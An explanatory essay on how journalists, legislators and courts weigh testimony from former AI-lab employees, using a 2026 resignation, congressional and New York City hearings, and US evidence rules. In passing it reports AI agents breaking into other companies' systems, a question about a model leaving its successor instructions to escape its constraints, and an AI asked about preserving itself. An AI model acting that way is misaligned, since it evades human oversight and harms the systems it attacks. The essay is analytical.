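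If the reporter then confirms that the source was on the testing team and sees a document that fits the account, the 6% might drop to 2%, which raises the ratio to 25 and the probability to 86%. An unnamed source whom a good reporter has checked can therefore be better evidence than a named person whom nobody has checked. But readers only benefit if the story describes the checks instead of just using the phrase "sources said."

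### How outlets described Jacob Coxon

Coxon was not anonymous and his posts were public, so reporters mainly had to decide how to describe him and his claims. They described his seniority differently. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* cited unnamed "reports" that he was a core contributor to GPT-4o. *Anthropic研究员辞职 批评AI安全竞赛 两家公司均未负责任行事* (2026), on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, noted that he was listed as an author on OpenAI's safety report for that model. Readers can check the authorship, but it is weaker evidence of seniority because OpenAI listed hundreds of authors.

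The Free Press Journal also reported that Coxon had moved from training models to safety research a week before he resigned. If so, ABC News had some basis for calling him a former safety researcher.

The labels were more misleading than the job titles. Axios's headline called Coxon a "whistleblower", which normally means someone who exposes wrongdoing, but he said in the same article that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. The label in The Information's *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw* has the opposite fault, since readers may dismiss a "doomsayer" before they know what he said.

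Many headlines also mixed observation with forecast. Coxon was describing his colleagues' views when he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Overton (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher quits over AI safety fears*, kept the whole sentence in the headline. Welch (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, and The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) shortened it into Coxon's own warning. The short version doesn't misstate his opinion, since he does fear this, but it replaces a claim about his colleagues' beliefs, which he was well placed to know, with a prediction for which his job gave him much less evidence.

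The word "saw" causes a similar problem. Axios ended its interview by describing Coxon as one of several people warning that "what they saw could end humanity". He had seen current models but feared future ones. CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* was clearer, because "could grow" places the danger in the future.

Some outlets attributed statements to the wrong speaker or changed the wording. An AI-generated summary on The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) said that Anthropic "admits" it has no clear plan for controlling superintelligent AI. The source was presumably Evan Hubinger's post, which Huxiu described as a personal response. A company's admission would be stronger evidence than one employee's assessment, even a senior employee's. The quotation in the headline doesn't appear in Coxon's seven posts, where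 he wrote "gambling with our lives". The Free Press Journal quoted him as calling the race "an arrogant gamble", but he wrote "hubristic gamble" in his post. He may have used the outlets' wording in interviews, or an editor may have translated his words into another language and back. Readers can check the exact wording in the posts, which take about two minutes to read.

### "Insider" as a credential

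The morning after the resignation, VandeHei and Allen (2026) quoted Coxon, Hubinger and Samuel Marks at length in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. They called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", which is more candid than most coverage. But they argued that it would be "reckless" not to take these people seriously, because they see models that the public can't.

That access helps with claims about what those models can do, but much less with forecasts of extinction. A story could make this limit clear by replacing "insider" with the person's job and what they worked on, such as "a researcher who trained models at two labs".

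VandeHei and Allen also wrote in the article's opening that all three had warned of destruction "this decade", but Hubinger had written "within the next decade" and Marks "in the next few years". Readers could spot the difference because the original posts appeared underneath.

### Reach and repetition

According to paddo, the first post had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's 2024 announcement of his resignation from OpenAI. But Leike's first-hand complaint about his team's computing power was better evidence about conditions inside a lab.

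A large audience helps with claims that other people can easily check. Hundreds of Coxon's former colleagues must have seen the posts, so somebody would probably have objected within hours if he had invented his job, but the audience couldn't test his forecast.

Repetition can make one source look like many. Raw Story's *AI whistleblowers sound blaring alarm for end-of-decade doom* (2026) retold the Axios article about the three researchers. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* retold the Axios interview. MPR News, a Minnesota broadcaster, ran the same AP report by Huamani that Fortune had used, under a plainer headline about a researcher who "resigns with warning". Someone who read the interview, Kanchwala's article and both copies of the AP report would have seen four stories, but Coxon was the only source in them for what he saw or believed.

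### The dispute between Axios and Dario Amodei

A disagreement over an Axios story in November 2026 raised many of the same points. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported on 25 November that a "consensus has developed among some employees" at Anthropic that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI. Mills attributed this to "people familiar with internal discussions".

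The story also used Amodei's public remarks to describe his views. In a February interview with the New York Times, he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In 2024 he suggested that AI systems might one day run research groups and give orders to people. Mills also cited an old product slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

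*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that Amodei replied the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest he wanted to "surrender human free will". He wanted AI to remain subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it finish a task such as designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reported that Amodei accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, agreed with that criticism, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

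An Axios spokesperson told Newsweek that the story "speaks for itself" and had covered Anthropic's response at length, according to Castro. But the story gave the company's reply one sentence, although Mills also quoted Amodei's earlier remark that there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge".

Readers can check some of these claims much better than others:

- They can check Amodei's past remarks, because Axios linked to the interviews and the essay. He did say that he wanted AI to make some life-critical decisions.
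- They can check that "free will" was Axios' phrase and its unnamed critics', and that the story contains no quotation in which Amodei calls for surrendering it.
- They can check that the rival executives Axios quoted had not named Anthropic. The idea that they were aiming at Amodei was an interpretation.
- They can't check what the employees think. The story doesn't say how many people described these discussions, whether they worked at Anthropic, or how many employees held the view. "Consensus among some employees" could describe five people or five hundred.
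- They can't tell from the slide's wording who wrote it, whether it was partly a joke, or whether anyone at the company adopted it.

Amodei and Axios can therefore both be right about most of this. Amodei's reply confirmed that he favours letting AI make some important decisions, but the evidence that he wants people to give up governing themselves is weak. The claim about his staff remains open, because neither response contradicted it. Amodei's denial was about his own beliefs, and Anthropic's statement to Axios covered only his public remarks and how the company trains Claude.

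Amodei also had a strong reason to reject an alarming description of his views, because Anthropic had gone public the week before and its shares fell below their offer price that Wednesday. Some of Axios' sources may have worked for competitors, who would benefit from that description. Axios could have helped readers by saying how many sources it had and what kind of jobs they did. A story it published the day before about unreleased models cited more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI.

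News outlets can easily make a denial look like the end of such a dispute. The Straits Times' headline, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), is accurate, but someone who reads only the headline might think the denial disproved the whole report. The article's photo caption adds the important detail that Amodei "did not address his previous remarks on the topic". Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) republished Axios' follow-up on a Lebanese news site and added no new evidence.

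A documented denial can be much stronger evidence against a claim than a general one. Suppose companies issue general denials of 95% of false accusations and 80% of true ones. The likelihood ratio is then 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, so a reader who thought the skipped-test claim was 71% likely should lower that only to about 67%. Now suppose the company publishes dated test results, which it could do for 60% of false accusations but only 5% of true ones. The ratio is then 0.05/0.60, or about 0.08, and the probability falls from 71% to 17%. A reporter who writes "the company denied the claim" without saying which kind of denial it was leaves out most of what readers need to judge the claim.

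## How legislators use former employees as witnesses

Legislators can question both the former employee and the company, put them under oath, and demand records that would show who is right. A reporter who doubts a company's denial can often do little more than print it. But legislators often use only some of these powers, and a hearing ends without anyone having to decide which witness was correct.

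### What a hearing adds and what it lacks

A legislative committee can do several things that an interviewer can't:

- It can put witnesses under oath.
- It can issue a subpoena, an order to testify or hand over documents. In Congress the majority party usually controls this power. In August 2026 House Democrats, who were in the minority, wanted AI chief executives to testify under oath, but only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could make that happen, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*.
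- It can question both sides on the same day, so that a company has to respond to a specific claim in public.
- It can send written questions, which give a company time to search its records and give the public a dated answer to compare with later events.

An oath is less useful for testimony about beliefs than for testimony about facts. In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told a House subcommittee under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive. Within weeks the New York Times reported on internal papers from one of the companies, Brown & Williamson, including a 1963 memo in which its top lawyer wrote that nicotine was addictive. Prosecutors investigated but never charged the executives with perjury, which would have required proving what each man believed. Much of what former lab employees and executives tell legislators is also about beliefs and forecasts, so an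 oath adds little to it.

Hearings also lack most of a court's safeguards. Witnesses can repeat rumours and offer opinions on subjects outside their expertise. Members of Congress usually get about five minutes each and take turns by party, so a member may run out of time during a promising line of questions, and the next may change the subject. Nobody has to make a finding of fact afterwards, and if the committee publishes a report, the majority party usually writes it.

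Some members question witnesses to send a political message rather than to gather information. The political scientist Ju Yeon Park studied this grandstanding in *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* (2021), using transcripts of 12,820 House committee hearings. She trained a program on human judgments to score each statement for grandstanding. Minority-party members grandstanded more when the other party controlled both Congress and the presidency. On powerful committees, ordinary members grandstanded more than chairs. Park argues that members with little power to pass laws use hearings to please an audience instead.

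### The Senate's "Insiders' Perspectives" hearing

On 17 September 2024 the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held a hearing called "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives". Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley was the senior Republican. There were four witnesses, none of whom could answer for OpenAI, Google or Meta. William Saunders had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff and had signed the Right to Warn letter. Helen Toner had been on OpenAI's board. Margaret Mitchell had co-led Google's Ethical AI team, and David Evan Harris had worked on responsible AI at Meta.

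The table sorts the main claims that Saunders and Toner made.

| Claim | How the witness could know | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Saunders: for long periods, security flaws would have let him and hundreds of other engineers steal OpenAI's most advanced models, including GPT-4 | First-hand, at least about his own access | Dated access settings and repair records |
| Saunders: OpenAI repeatedly put the speed of a release ahead of rigorous testing | Partly first-hand, partly a judgment | Test plans and release dates |
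| Saunders: the new model o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat | OpenAI's own safety report, published after he left | The report |
| Saunders: AGI could arrive in as little as three years | Forecast | Events up to September 2027 |
| Toner: leading labs seriously intend to build AGI, and some of their staff think it could be one to three years away | What colleagues and others in the industry told her | A survey of staff |
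| Toner: a company's internal guardrails are fragile when money is at stake | Inference from her time on the board | Board minutes and messages |

The security claim was the most valuable because it was specific and outsiders had no way to discover it. It also fits Leopold Aschenbrenner's complaint about OpenAI's security, though he and the witness had worked on the same team and may have formed their views together. OpenAI could have confirmed or refuted the claim from its own records, but the subcommittee doesn't seem to have publicly asked for them.

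Other senators had asked OpenAI for information that summer, before the hearing. Brian Schatz and four colleagues wrote to Sam Altman in July about the company's safety commitments, including the promised 20% of computing power. Chuck Grassley asked for copies of OpenAI's employment and severance agreements. Altman then posted that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". The 2023 promise had been about controlling superintelligent AI, so he had replaced it with a broader promise that was easier to keep. Readers could see the change because both promises were in writing.

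The hearing may have done more to advance legislation than to establish facts. Saunders asked for better whistleblower protections, and eight months later Hawley was among the senators who backed Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act. But a senator can support that bill without deciding whether Saunders was right about security.

### The New York City Council hearing

The New York City Council questioned both sides at a hearing on AI risks on 5 October 2026. It was the council's first hearing for all 51 members since 2022, according to Stan (2026), in *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'*. Speaker Julie Menin chaired it with Council Member Carmen De La Rosa. The council was considering ten bills, including one to require outside approval for some AI systems and another to give whistleblowers a share of the fines when AI companies break the law.

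Menin had decided some things before the hearing. Gioino (2026), in *New York City writes bill to rein in AI*, reported on the legislation ten days before any witness spoke. That is normal, since legislators often hold hearings on bills they have already written. Menin also said, in a statement quoted by Chen (2026) in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, that "Whistleblowers are why the world learned of the potential dangers of AI". This gave whistleblowers too much credit, because Hugging Face and OpenAI had disclosed the July attack themselves. Chen also reported that Menin invited other current and former employees to come forward, confidentially if they preferred, which could produce better evidence than anything said in public.

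Three former employees opened the hearing. Jacob Coxon testified voluntarily and in person. Menin had asked him to appear, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, and Daniel Kokotajlo testified remotely under subpoena, which Gioino called rare for the council.

A subpoena can help a witness who is willing to talk but worried about breaching a contract, so it doesn't show that the witness was reluctant. Kokotajlo had testified to the Senate five days earlier, and Turner had already published an essay about his main subject, his attempt to stop Google's contract with the Pentagon. The subpoenas may have given both men some legal protection, but the public probably would have heard much the same from them anyway.

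Most of the former employees' reported testimony consisted of general descriptions and forecasts:

- Coxon said it was more likely than not that people would lose control of AI. This went further than his September posts, which had reported that AI's builders thought it *could* kill everyone. He also described his last work at Anthropic as an effort to "automate" himself, a first-hand detail about his own job. He added that staff no longer check AI-written code very carefully.
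- Kokotajlo said that labs were already poor at noticing when an AI system has the wrong goals and would get worse at it. He called the field "more like psychology than engineering". As an example he used the Hugging Face attack, which he said OpenAI took days to discover.
- Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three".

Kokotajlo's example matches OpenAI's dates, which put the delay at ten days, and a council member could have confirmed it from the published report in a few minutes. The Associated Press story *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) described the three as "recently departed". That was true of Coxon and Turner, but Kokotajlo had left OpenAI two and a half years earlier.

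### How the companies answered

The council had wanted chief executives. OpenAI sent Morgan Dwyer, its head of policy development and operations. Google sent Alice Friend and Meta sent Shane Cahill, both policy directors. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who heads its Frontier Red Team, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities. Judging by their titles, only Graham had the job of finding out what the models could do, and the others were better placed to explain their companies' positions. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sent nobody despite a subpoena. Stan reported that Menin planned to go to court, so a subpoena may take months to produce a witness.

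Menin asked each company to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario". Dwyer said "I don't know", and added that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none would be acceptable. Izaguirre reported that Menin called this "flippant at best". Cahill said he didn't have a precise framework in front of him for measuring the risk, and Menin called the lack of an answer "troubling at best", according to BKReader's *AI Could ‘End in Human Extinction’*.

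Menin's frustration is understandable, since executives at these companies have warned of catastrophe themselves. But "I don't know" was probably the most accurate answer, because nobody has a reliable way to calculate this probability. The former employees' figures were personal estimates. If legislators criticise a witness for admitting uncertainty but don't ask the others where their numbers came from, future witnesses will learn to give a number even when they have no good basis for one.

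Dwyer then said that companies should not train models unless they can make an extremely strong case that people can keep them under control. This was more useful than any percentage because legislators can check whether a company meets that standard. A member could have asked to see the written case OpenAI had prepared before training the models that attacked Hugging Face, and asked who had approved it. If no such document existed, the council would have learned that OpenAI had not followed the standard its own witness endorsed.

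Menin also asked whether the companies had liability insurance for a catastrophe. The privacy group EPIC (2026), whose lawyer testified later that day, reported that none of the four could confirm it. This was a better question, because a company can look up whether it has such a policy. The witnesses may not have known, in which case a written follow-up would settle it.

Jumaane Williams, New York City's elected Public Advocate, asked the AI companies which safeguard they would resist most strongly (New York City Public Advocate, *NYC PUBLIC ADVOCATE QUESTIONS A.I. INDUSTRY LEADERS ABOUT DANGERS AND SAFEGUARDS*, 2026). Policy directors are well placed to answer that, but they have a reason not to. He also cited his own exchange with Claude about how far an AI might go to preserve itself. The exchange has the same weakness as Blake Lemoine's transcript of LaMDA.

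### Whether anyone tested the former employees' knowledge

Izaguirre's report doesn't mention any council member asking the former employees how they knew what they said, or anyone asking Alice Friend, who was there to speak for Google, to respond to Turner's account of the Pentagon contract. But these omissions are weak evidence that nobody asked, because a short news story can cover only a fraction of a long hearing, and reporters tend to include a warning about extinction before a question about dates.

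According to *NYC Council hearing transcripts*, published by the civic technology group BetaNYC, the hearing lasted ten hours and eight minutes and had 106 speakers, who took 830 turns. The average turn was therefore about 44 seconds. That is enough time for a question and an answer, but testing a claim usually takes several questions in a row, such as "Did you see that yourself?", "When?" and "Who else was there?"

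The panel of former employees went first, so council members could ask the companies about its testimony. The former employees couldn't respond to what the companies said unless the council recalled them.

### What Congress did after Coxon resigned

Coxon's posts appeared on 8 September 2026, and within three days dozens of members of Congress had called for action, according to Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. To judge how much of the response he caused, it helps to separate what Congress was already doing from what came afterwards:

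- Senate Majority Leader John Thune said in late July that he had been working on an AI bill "for quite a while", as Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) noted. Coxon can't have prompted that.
- In August, 51 House Democrats signed letters to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had broken into other companies' systems, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*. The 23 questions to OpenAI included whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. These letters also came before the posts.
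- On 9 September Axios reported that Senator Bernie Sanders would hold a bipartisan briefing on AI the following week. The speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack, according to Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Sanders may have planned it before Coxon resigned.
- Also that week, Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session on AI, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee. Solender presented these as responses to the warnings from Coxon and his former colleagues.
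- International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026) reported on 10 September that the Senate was investigating OpenAI. The Hugging Face attack seems a likelier cause than a resignation from Anthropic.
- On 30 September a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents, at which Kokotajlo testified. Hawley, its chairman, said Altman had declined an invitation, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

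Coxon's clearest effect was to get more politicians to pay attention. Reuters reported that the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings from lab staff and included lawmakers who don't often engage forcefully with AI policy. Political scientists call this agenda-setting, which means influencing what politicians discuss rather than what they conclude.

Legislation moved much more slowly. Solender found that congressional leaders showed little urgency, and the House had only four working days left before the November election. On 9 October, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that a bill by Thune and the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar still seemed far from a deal. *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that in November legislators from both parties formed a caucus, an informal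 group, to work on AI safety laws.

This activity is not evidence that Coxon was right. The members who called for action had mostly read the same posts as everyone else, and an equally alarming warning from someone who was mistaken might have produced the same response. Most of them were Democrats, who controlled neither chamber nor the White House. According to Park's findings, members without that control have the strongest reason to use an issue for political messaging.

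Doubts from politicians can be just as uninformative. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. It is reasonable to consider an extreme forecast unlikely at first, but the lawmaker gave no sign of having looked into the matter, and called it "a waste" to have staff learn a lot about AI if a select committee could do it for them.

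Testimony that puts an issue on the legislative agenda can lead to proof if legislators then investigate. A committee with subpoena power could obtain messages in which executives discussed extinction and compare them with the executives' public statements. This would test Coxon's claim that executives soften their fears for the press. Convening a special session or select committee would not test the claim unless someone also requested the records.

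### Who gets to testify

*How Are Politicians Informed?* (2023), by the political scientists Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You, is the largest study of congressional witnesses. It covers 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 committee hearings from 1960 to 2018, about ten per hearing. It records what kind of organisation each witness came from and measures how much analytical information different kinds of witnesses gave.

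Ban, Park and You found that the amount of analysis in testimony varied with the type of witness, and that partisan considerations affected how much committees turned to outsiders and which ones they chose. So the list of witnesses at a hearing partly reflects what the committee wanted to hear. The study doesn't show how often witnesses were right, because analytical testimony can still be wrong. Its data also end before former lab employees became regular witnesses.

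One reason to rely on former employees is that the companies control the facts. A company can decline an invitation, as Altman did, or send someone who doesn't know the answer. Legislators then need a witness who can tell them which records exist and what to ask for. Saunders could tell senators about a security problem at OpenAI that they would not otherwise have known to ask about. Outside experts can explain how AI works but can't say what happened inside a particular lab. If committees refused to hear former employees because they might be biased, they would depend even more on the companies.

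The objection to relying on this testimony is that committees choose witnesses who suit them. Suppose 40 former employees are willing to testify and 10 of them are alarmed. If a committee picked three at random, the chance that all three were alarmed would be only 1.2%. A chair who wants alarming testimony can almost certainly find three alarmed witnesses, and a chair who wants to protect the industry can just as easily find three contented ones. Three witnesses who agree therefore show almost nothing about what former employees in general think. This selection comes on top of the earlier filters on who leaves a lab and who speaks up.

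The choice of witnesses also influences what a hearing covers. Before the New York hearing, the Democratic Socialists of America's Tech Action Working Group complained that Menin was giving AI companies the spotlight while New Yorkers were already living with AI's harms. Its *Listen to New Yorkers Not Billionaires* (2026) listed facial recognition and data centres' electricity use among the topics people could raise instead. EPIC also urged the council to address present harms. Former lab researchers know little more than anyone else about facial recognition or data centres' electricity use, so a hearing that opens with them will tend to be about future models. Their warnings may still be right, but hearing from them first can make one risk look more important than others simply because its witnesses are more famous.

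Committees would reduce both problems if they used former employees to find evidence instead of treating their opinions as evidence. A chair could ask each witness in advance to mark which statements they know first-hand, and let the other political party invite a former employee who disagrees. The committee could then send the specific claims to the company, set a deadline for the relevant records, and publish the reply. The senators who heard Saunders testify in 2024 could still ask OpenAI when it found and fixed the flaws he described.

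## How courts test former employees' evidence

A trial has to end in a decision, so a court can't leave conflicting accounts unresolved as a Senate hearing can. US federal courts therefore have detailed rules about what a witness may tell a jury and how the other side may test it.

Suppose investors sue a lab, claiming it misled them about safety, and call a former member of its testing team. She had posted on X: "We never ran the biology test before the March release. My manager said the schedule left no time for it. The release was reckless, and the next model could help someone make a weapon." Under the U.S. *Federal Rules of Evidence*, the investors' lawyers would have to show that each sentence is admissible before reading it to the jury.

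### What she saw and what she thinks

Under Rule 602, a witness may testify about something only if there is enough evidence that she has personal knowledge of it. Her own word can supply that evidence. If a former employee explains that she was on the team and would have helped run the test, she can tell the jury that nobody ran it. The bar is low because the judge decides only whether a jury could reasonably find that she knew, and the jurors then decide whether they believe her. But if she had only heard over lunch that another team skipped its test, the lab's lawyers could object.

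Rule 701 lets ordinary witnesses give an opinion only if it comes from what they perceived, helps the jury, and does not depend on specialised knowledge. A judge would probably let a former employee say that her team seemed rushed. The judge is less likely to let her call the team reckless, because the word adds little once she has described what happened.

Her forecast about weapons would have to meet Rule 702, which covers expert testimony. The investors would have to show that, more likely than not, her expertise would help the jury, she has enough facts, and she applied reliable methods to them properly. Years at a lab might establish her expertise but not the reliability of her methods. A judge could therefore exclude Alex Turner's estimate of the chance of an AI takeover and still let him describe how models behaved in his experiments.

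### Hearsay and the date of leaving

Hearsay is a statement made outside the current trial or hearing that a party offers to prove that what the statement says is true. Courts exclude it unless an exception applies, mainly because nobody could cross-examine the speaker when they made it. The former employee's post is hearsay if the investors offer it to prove that the team skipped the test, even though she wrote it herself. She would normally have to testify in court instead.

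Her manager's remark about the schedule is easier to use. Under Rule 801(d)(2)(D), the other side can use an employee's statement against the company, as if it were the company's own, if it concerned a matter within the employee's job and the employee made it while still working there. A textbook chapter, *§ 32.09 Agent Admissions*, gives the example of a truck driver who hits a car and admits he shouldn't have been drinking. Many older courts excluded such remarks because the driver had no authority to speak for the company, but the federal rule allows them.

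The date of a statement matters a great deal. If the former employee had messaged a colleague in March, while she still worked at the lab, that "we never ran the biology test", the investors could use the message against the lab. If she posted the same words a week after leaving, the lab generally wouldn't be responsible for them. *Rules 801 and 804*, an article about Colorado's matching rule, discusses a personnel manager who said that his company had dismissed a man because of his race. The manager later retired, but that makes no difference because he was still an employee when he said it.

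One reason for this rule is that current employees risk their jobs by saying damaging things about their employer, so they are unlikely to do so carelessly. But the same risk keeps many of them quiet, and former employees may be more candid. The rule only determines whom the court attributes a statement to, and doesn't imply that people's statements become less accurate after they leave.

The lab's opponents can use the rule to introduce its employees' statements against it, but the lab can't use the rule to introduce favourable ones. If OpenAI wanted to prove that it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns, its October memo to staff saying so would generally be hearsay.

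A statement can also be admissible for one purpose but not another. In his resignation email of April 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo said he had lost confidence in OpenAI's behaviour. A court could admit the email under the hearsay exception for state of mind as evidence of what he thought that month, but it couldn't use that exception to admit his recollections as proof of what OpenAI had done.

Since 1 December 2026, lawyers have been able to use a witness's earlier conflicting statement as proof of what it says, even if she didn't make it under oath. The change comes from an amendment that the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) adopted in April, and it applies as long as the witness testifies and the other side can cross-examine her. Previously, only a statement under oath could serve as proof. If a former employee posted that staff had skipped a test and then told a jury she wasn't sure, lawyers could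 use the post to make her look unreliable, but not to prove that staff had skipped the test. According to the advisory committee's note, the jury can watch her try to explain why her account changed, but a statement a jury may hear isn't necessarily enough to win the case.

### Company records

Business records are hearsay too, but Rule 803(6) allows them as evidence if someone with knowledge of the events made them at about the time they happened and the company routinely kept such records. The opponent can still have a record excluded by showing it is untrustworthy. An automatic log of safety tests would probably qualify, but a memo a manager wrote after the dispute began probably wouldn't.

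Rule 803(7) is especially useful for showing that a lab skipped a test, because it covers missing records. If the lab logged every test it ran that spring but has no entry for the biology test, the investors can offer the missing entry as evidence that nobody ran it.

Courts exclude some evidence for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Suppose the lab added an approval step after the March release. Under Rule 407, the investors couldn't use that improvement to prove that the lab had been negligent, partly because companies might otherwise hesitate to fix problems. A reader outside court isn't bound by this rule and can treat the change as mild evidence that something was wrong.

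### Cross-examination and bias

After the side that called a witness has questioned her, the other side can ask about the same subjects and about anything that affects her credibility. Its lawyers can use leading questions, such as "You weren't on the team in March, were you?" They can also confront her with earlier statements and ask about past dishonesty. Even the side that called her may attack her credibility.

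The Federal Rules of Evidence mention bias only in passing, but the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Abel* (1984) that lawyers may use it to challenge a witness. They can ask a former employee about her shares, her new employer and how she left. A motive to lie doesn't disqualify her from testifying, and jurors weigh her answers along with the rest of the evidence.

If either side asks, the judge must also keep most witnesses out of the courtroom while others testify, so that they can't adjust their accounts to match. Legislators who hear several former employees on one panel don't have this protection.

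### Subpoenas and secrets

A private non-disclosure agreement generally doesn't let someone refuse a court's subpoena. Lawyers can use a subpoena to demand documents or require a deposition, which is sworn questioning before trial. In federal civil cases a deposition can normally last up to seven hours, which leaves far more time for follow-up questions than a legislative hearing does.

If the answers would reveal trade secrets, the judge can issue a protective order. The order might allow only the lawyers and their experts to see a document, or require them to file it under seal. The judge can also narrow or cancel a subpoena that demands too much. Legal privilege still applies, so a former employee couldn't repeat what the lab's lawyer had advised.

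A court could use these tools to obtain the two internal documents that Mrinank Sharma named in his resignation letter, if they were relevant to a lawsuit. Under a protective order, the judge could read them, but the public might see only redacted pages.

### Unnamed former employees in fraud complaints

American courts have examined former employees' evidence most closely in securities fraud lawsuits. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 requires investors to state specific facts at the outset that give rise to a "strong inference" that a company's managers knew they were misleading people or were reckless about it, a state of mind lawyers call "scienter". In *Tellabs* (2007), the Supreme Court held that the inference must be at least as convincing as any innocent explanation. Investors usually can't demand company documents until they pass this test, so their lawyers look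 for former employees who will talk, often anonymously.

Judge Easterbrook (2007), writing for the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, took a strict view of former employees' evidence in *Higginbotham v. Baxter International Inc*. Baxter, a healthcare company, had announced in July 2004 that fraud at its Brazilian subsidiary had inflated three years of earnings. Nobody disputed the fraud, but the investors who sued had to show that managers at headquarters knew about it when they signed financial reports in March and May. The investors relied partly on three former employees and two consultants, all unnamed.

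Easterbrook wrote that unnamed sources might "have axes to grind", might be lying, or might not exist. A court has to compare the guilty explanation with innocent ones, and it can't do that properly without knowing who is speaking. He concluded that judges must discount these sources, usually steeply, but needn't ignore them. He also thought anonymity wouldn't protect them for long, because the company is entitled to learn the names of relevant witnesses later in the case.

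The investors would probably have lost even if the court had not discounted the sources' claims. One source claimed to have told Baxter's finance chief about the fraud in the first half of May. Even if that was true, it showed only that headquarters had learned enough to start investigating, which it did.

A critic on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2007) was surprised that judges would use *Tellabs* against confidential witnesses. The New York City Bar Association (2023) defended keeping names out of complaints, citing another appeals court's warning that disclosure can deter informants and invite retaliation. Easterbrook's argument that the names will come out anyway is weaker than it looks, because many cases end before that stage and an informant may reasonably want to risk being named only after a judge has found the case worth hearing. The Seventh Circuit itself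 was more receptive to unnamed sources in *Makor Issues & Rights v. Tellabs* (2008), where the sources were numerous and their jobs gave them first-hand knowledge of the facts.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, developed a more useful test. In *Zucco Partners v. Digimarc Corp*, Judge Bybee (2009) considered a maker of secure identity documents that had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 million. Digimarc admitted the accounting errors, so the question was again whether managers had made them deliberately or with extreme recklessness. The investors' 130-page complaint cited six unnamed witnesses.

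Bybee applied a two-part test. First, the complaint must describe each witness in enough detail to show that they are reliable and have personal knowledge of what they report. Judges consider how detailed and plausible the account is, the number of sources, and whether other evidence supports them. Second, what the witnesses report must point towards scienter, meaning an intent to deceive or deliberate recklessness. The complaint described all six witnesses' jobs clearly enough, but their accounts still failed the test.

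| Witness | How they knew | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human resources manager until 2002 | No basis given | Left too early, and had no first-hand knowledge of the finance department |
| Controller of the identity-document unit, from December 2001 to mid-2002 | Finance staff told them about events in 2003 | Left too early, and gave no specifics or dates |
| Financial analyst | A colleague reported what a unit president had told staff | "Triple hearsay", with no project or employee identified |
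| Supply-chain vice president, 2002 to early 2005 | Worked on inventory | Said the finance chief "had to have known", which is a conclusion about someone else's mind |
| Head of the unit's IT department | Dealt with the finance chief directly, but heard about suspicious accounting entries from others | The account of the entries was second-hand and didn't describe them |
| IT employee | A manager told them to remove a step in which supervisors approved staff hours | First-hand and specific, but the change could have been innocent |

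The former controller had held the right job, but that didn't help establish what happened after they left. The IT employee's account shows why the test needs its second part, since a witness can accurately describe an event that proves very little. Bybee treated hearsay as a sign that an account might be unreliable, especially when it lacked detail, but he did not exclude it automatically. He also said investors don't have to name their sources if documents or other facts support the claim well enough. The Ninth Circuit was still applying this test to former employees in 2024, according to Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit rejects securities claims, viewing confidential witness allegations with skepticism*.

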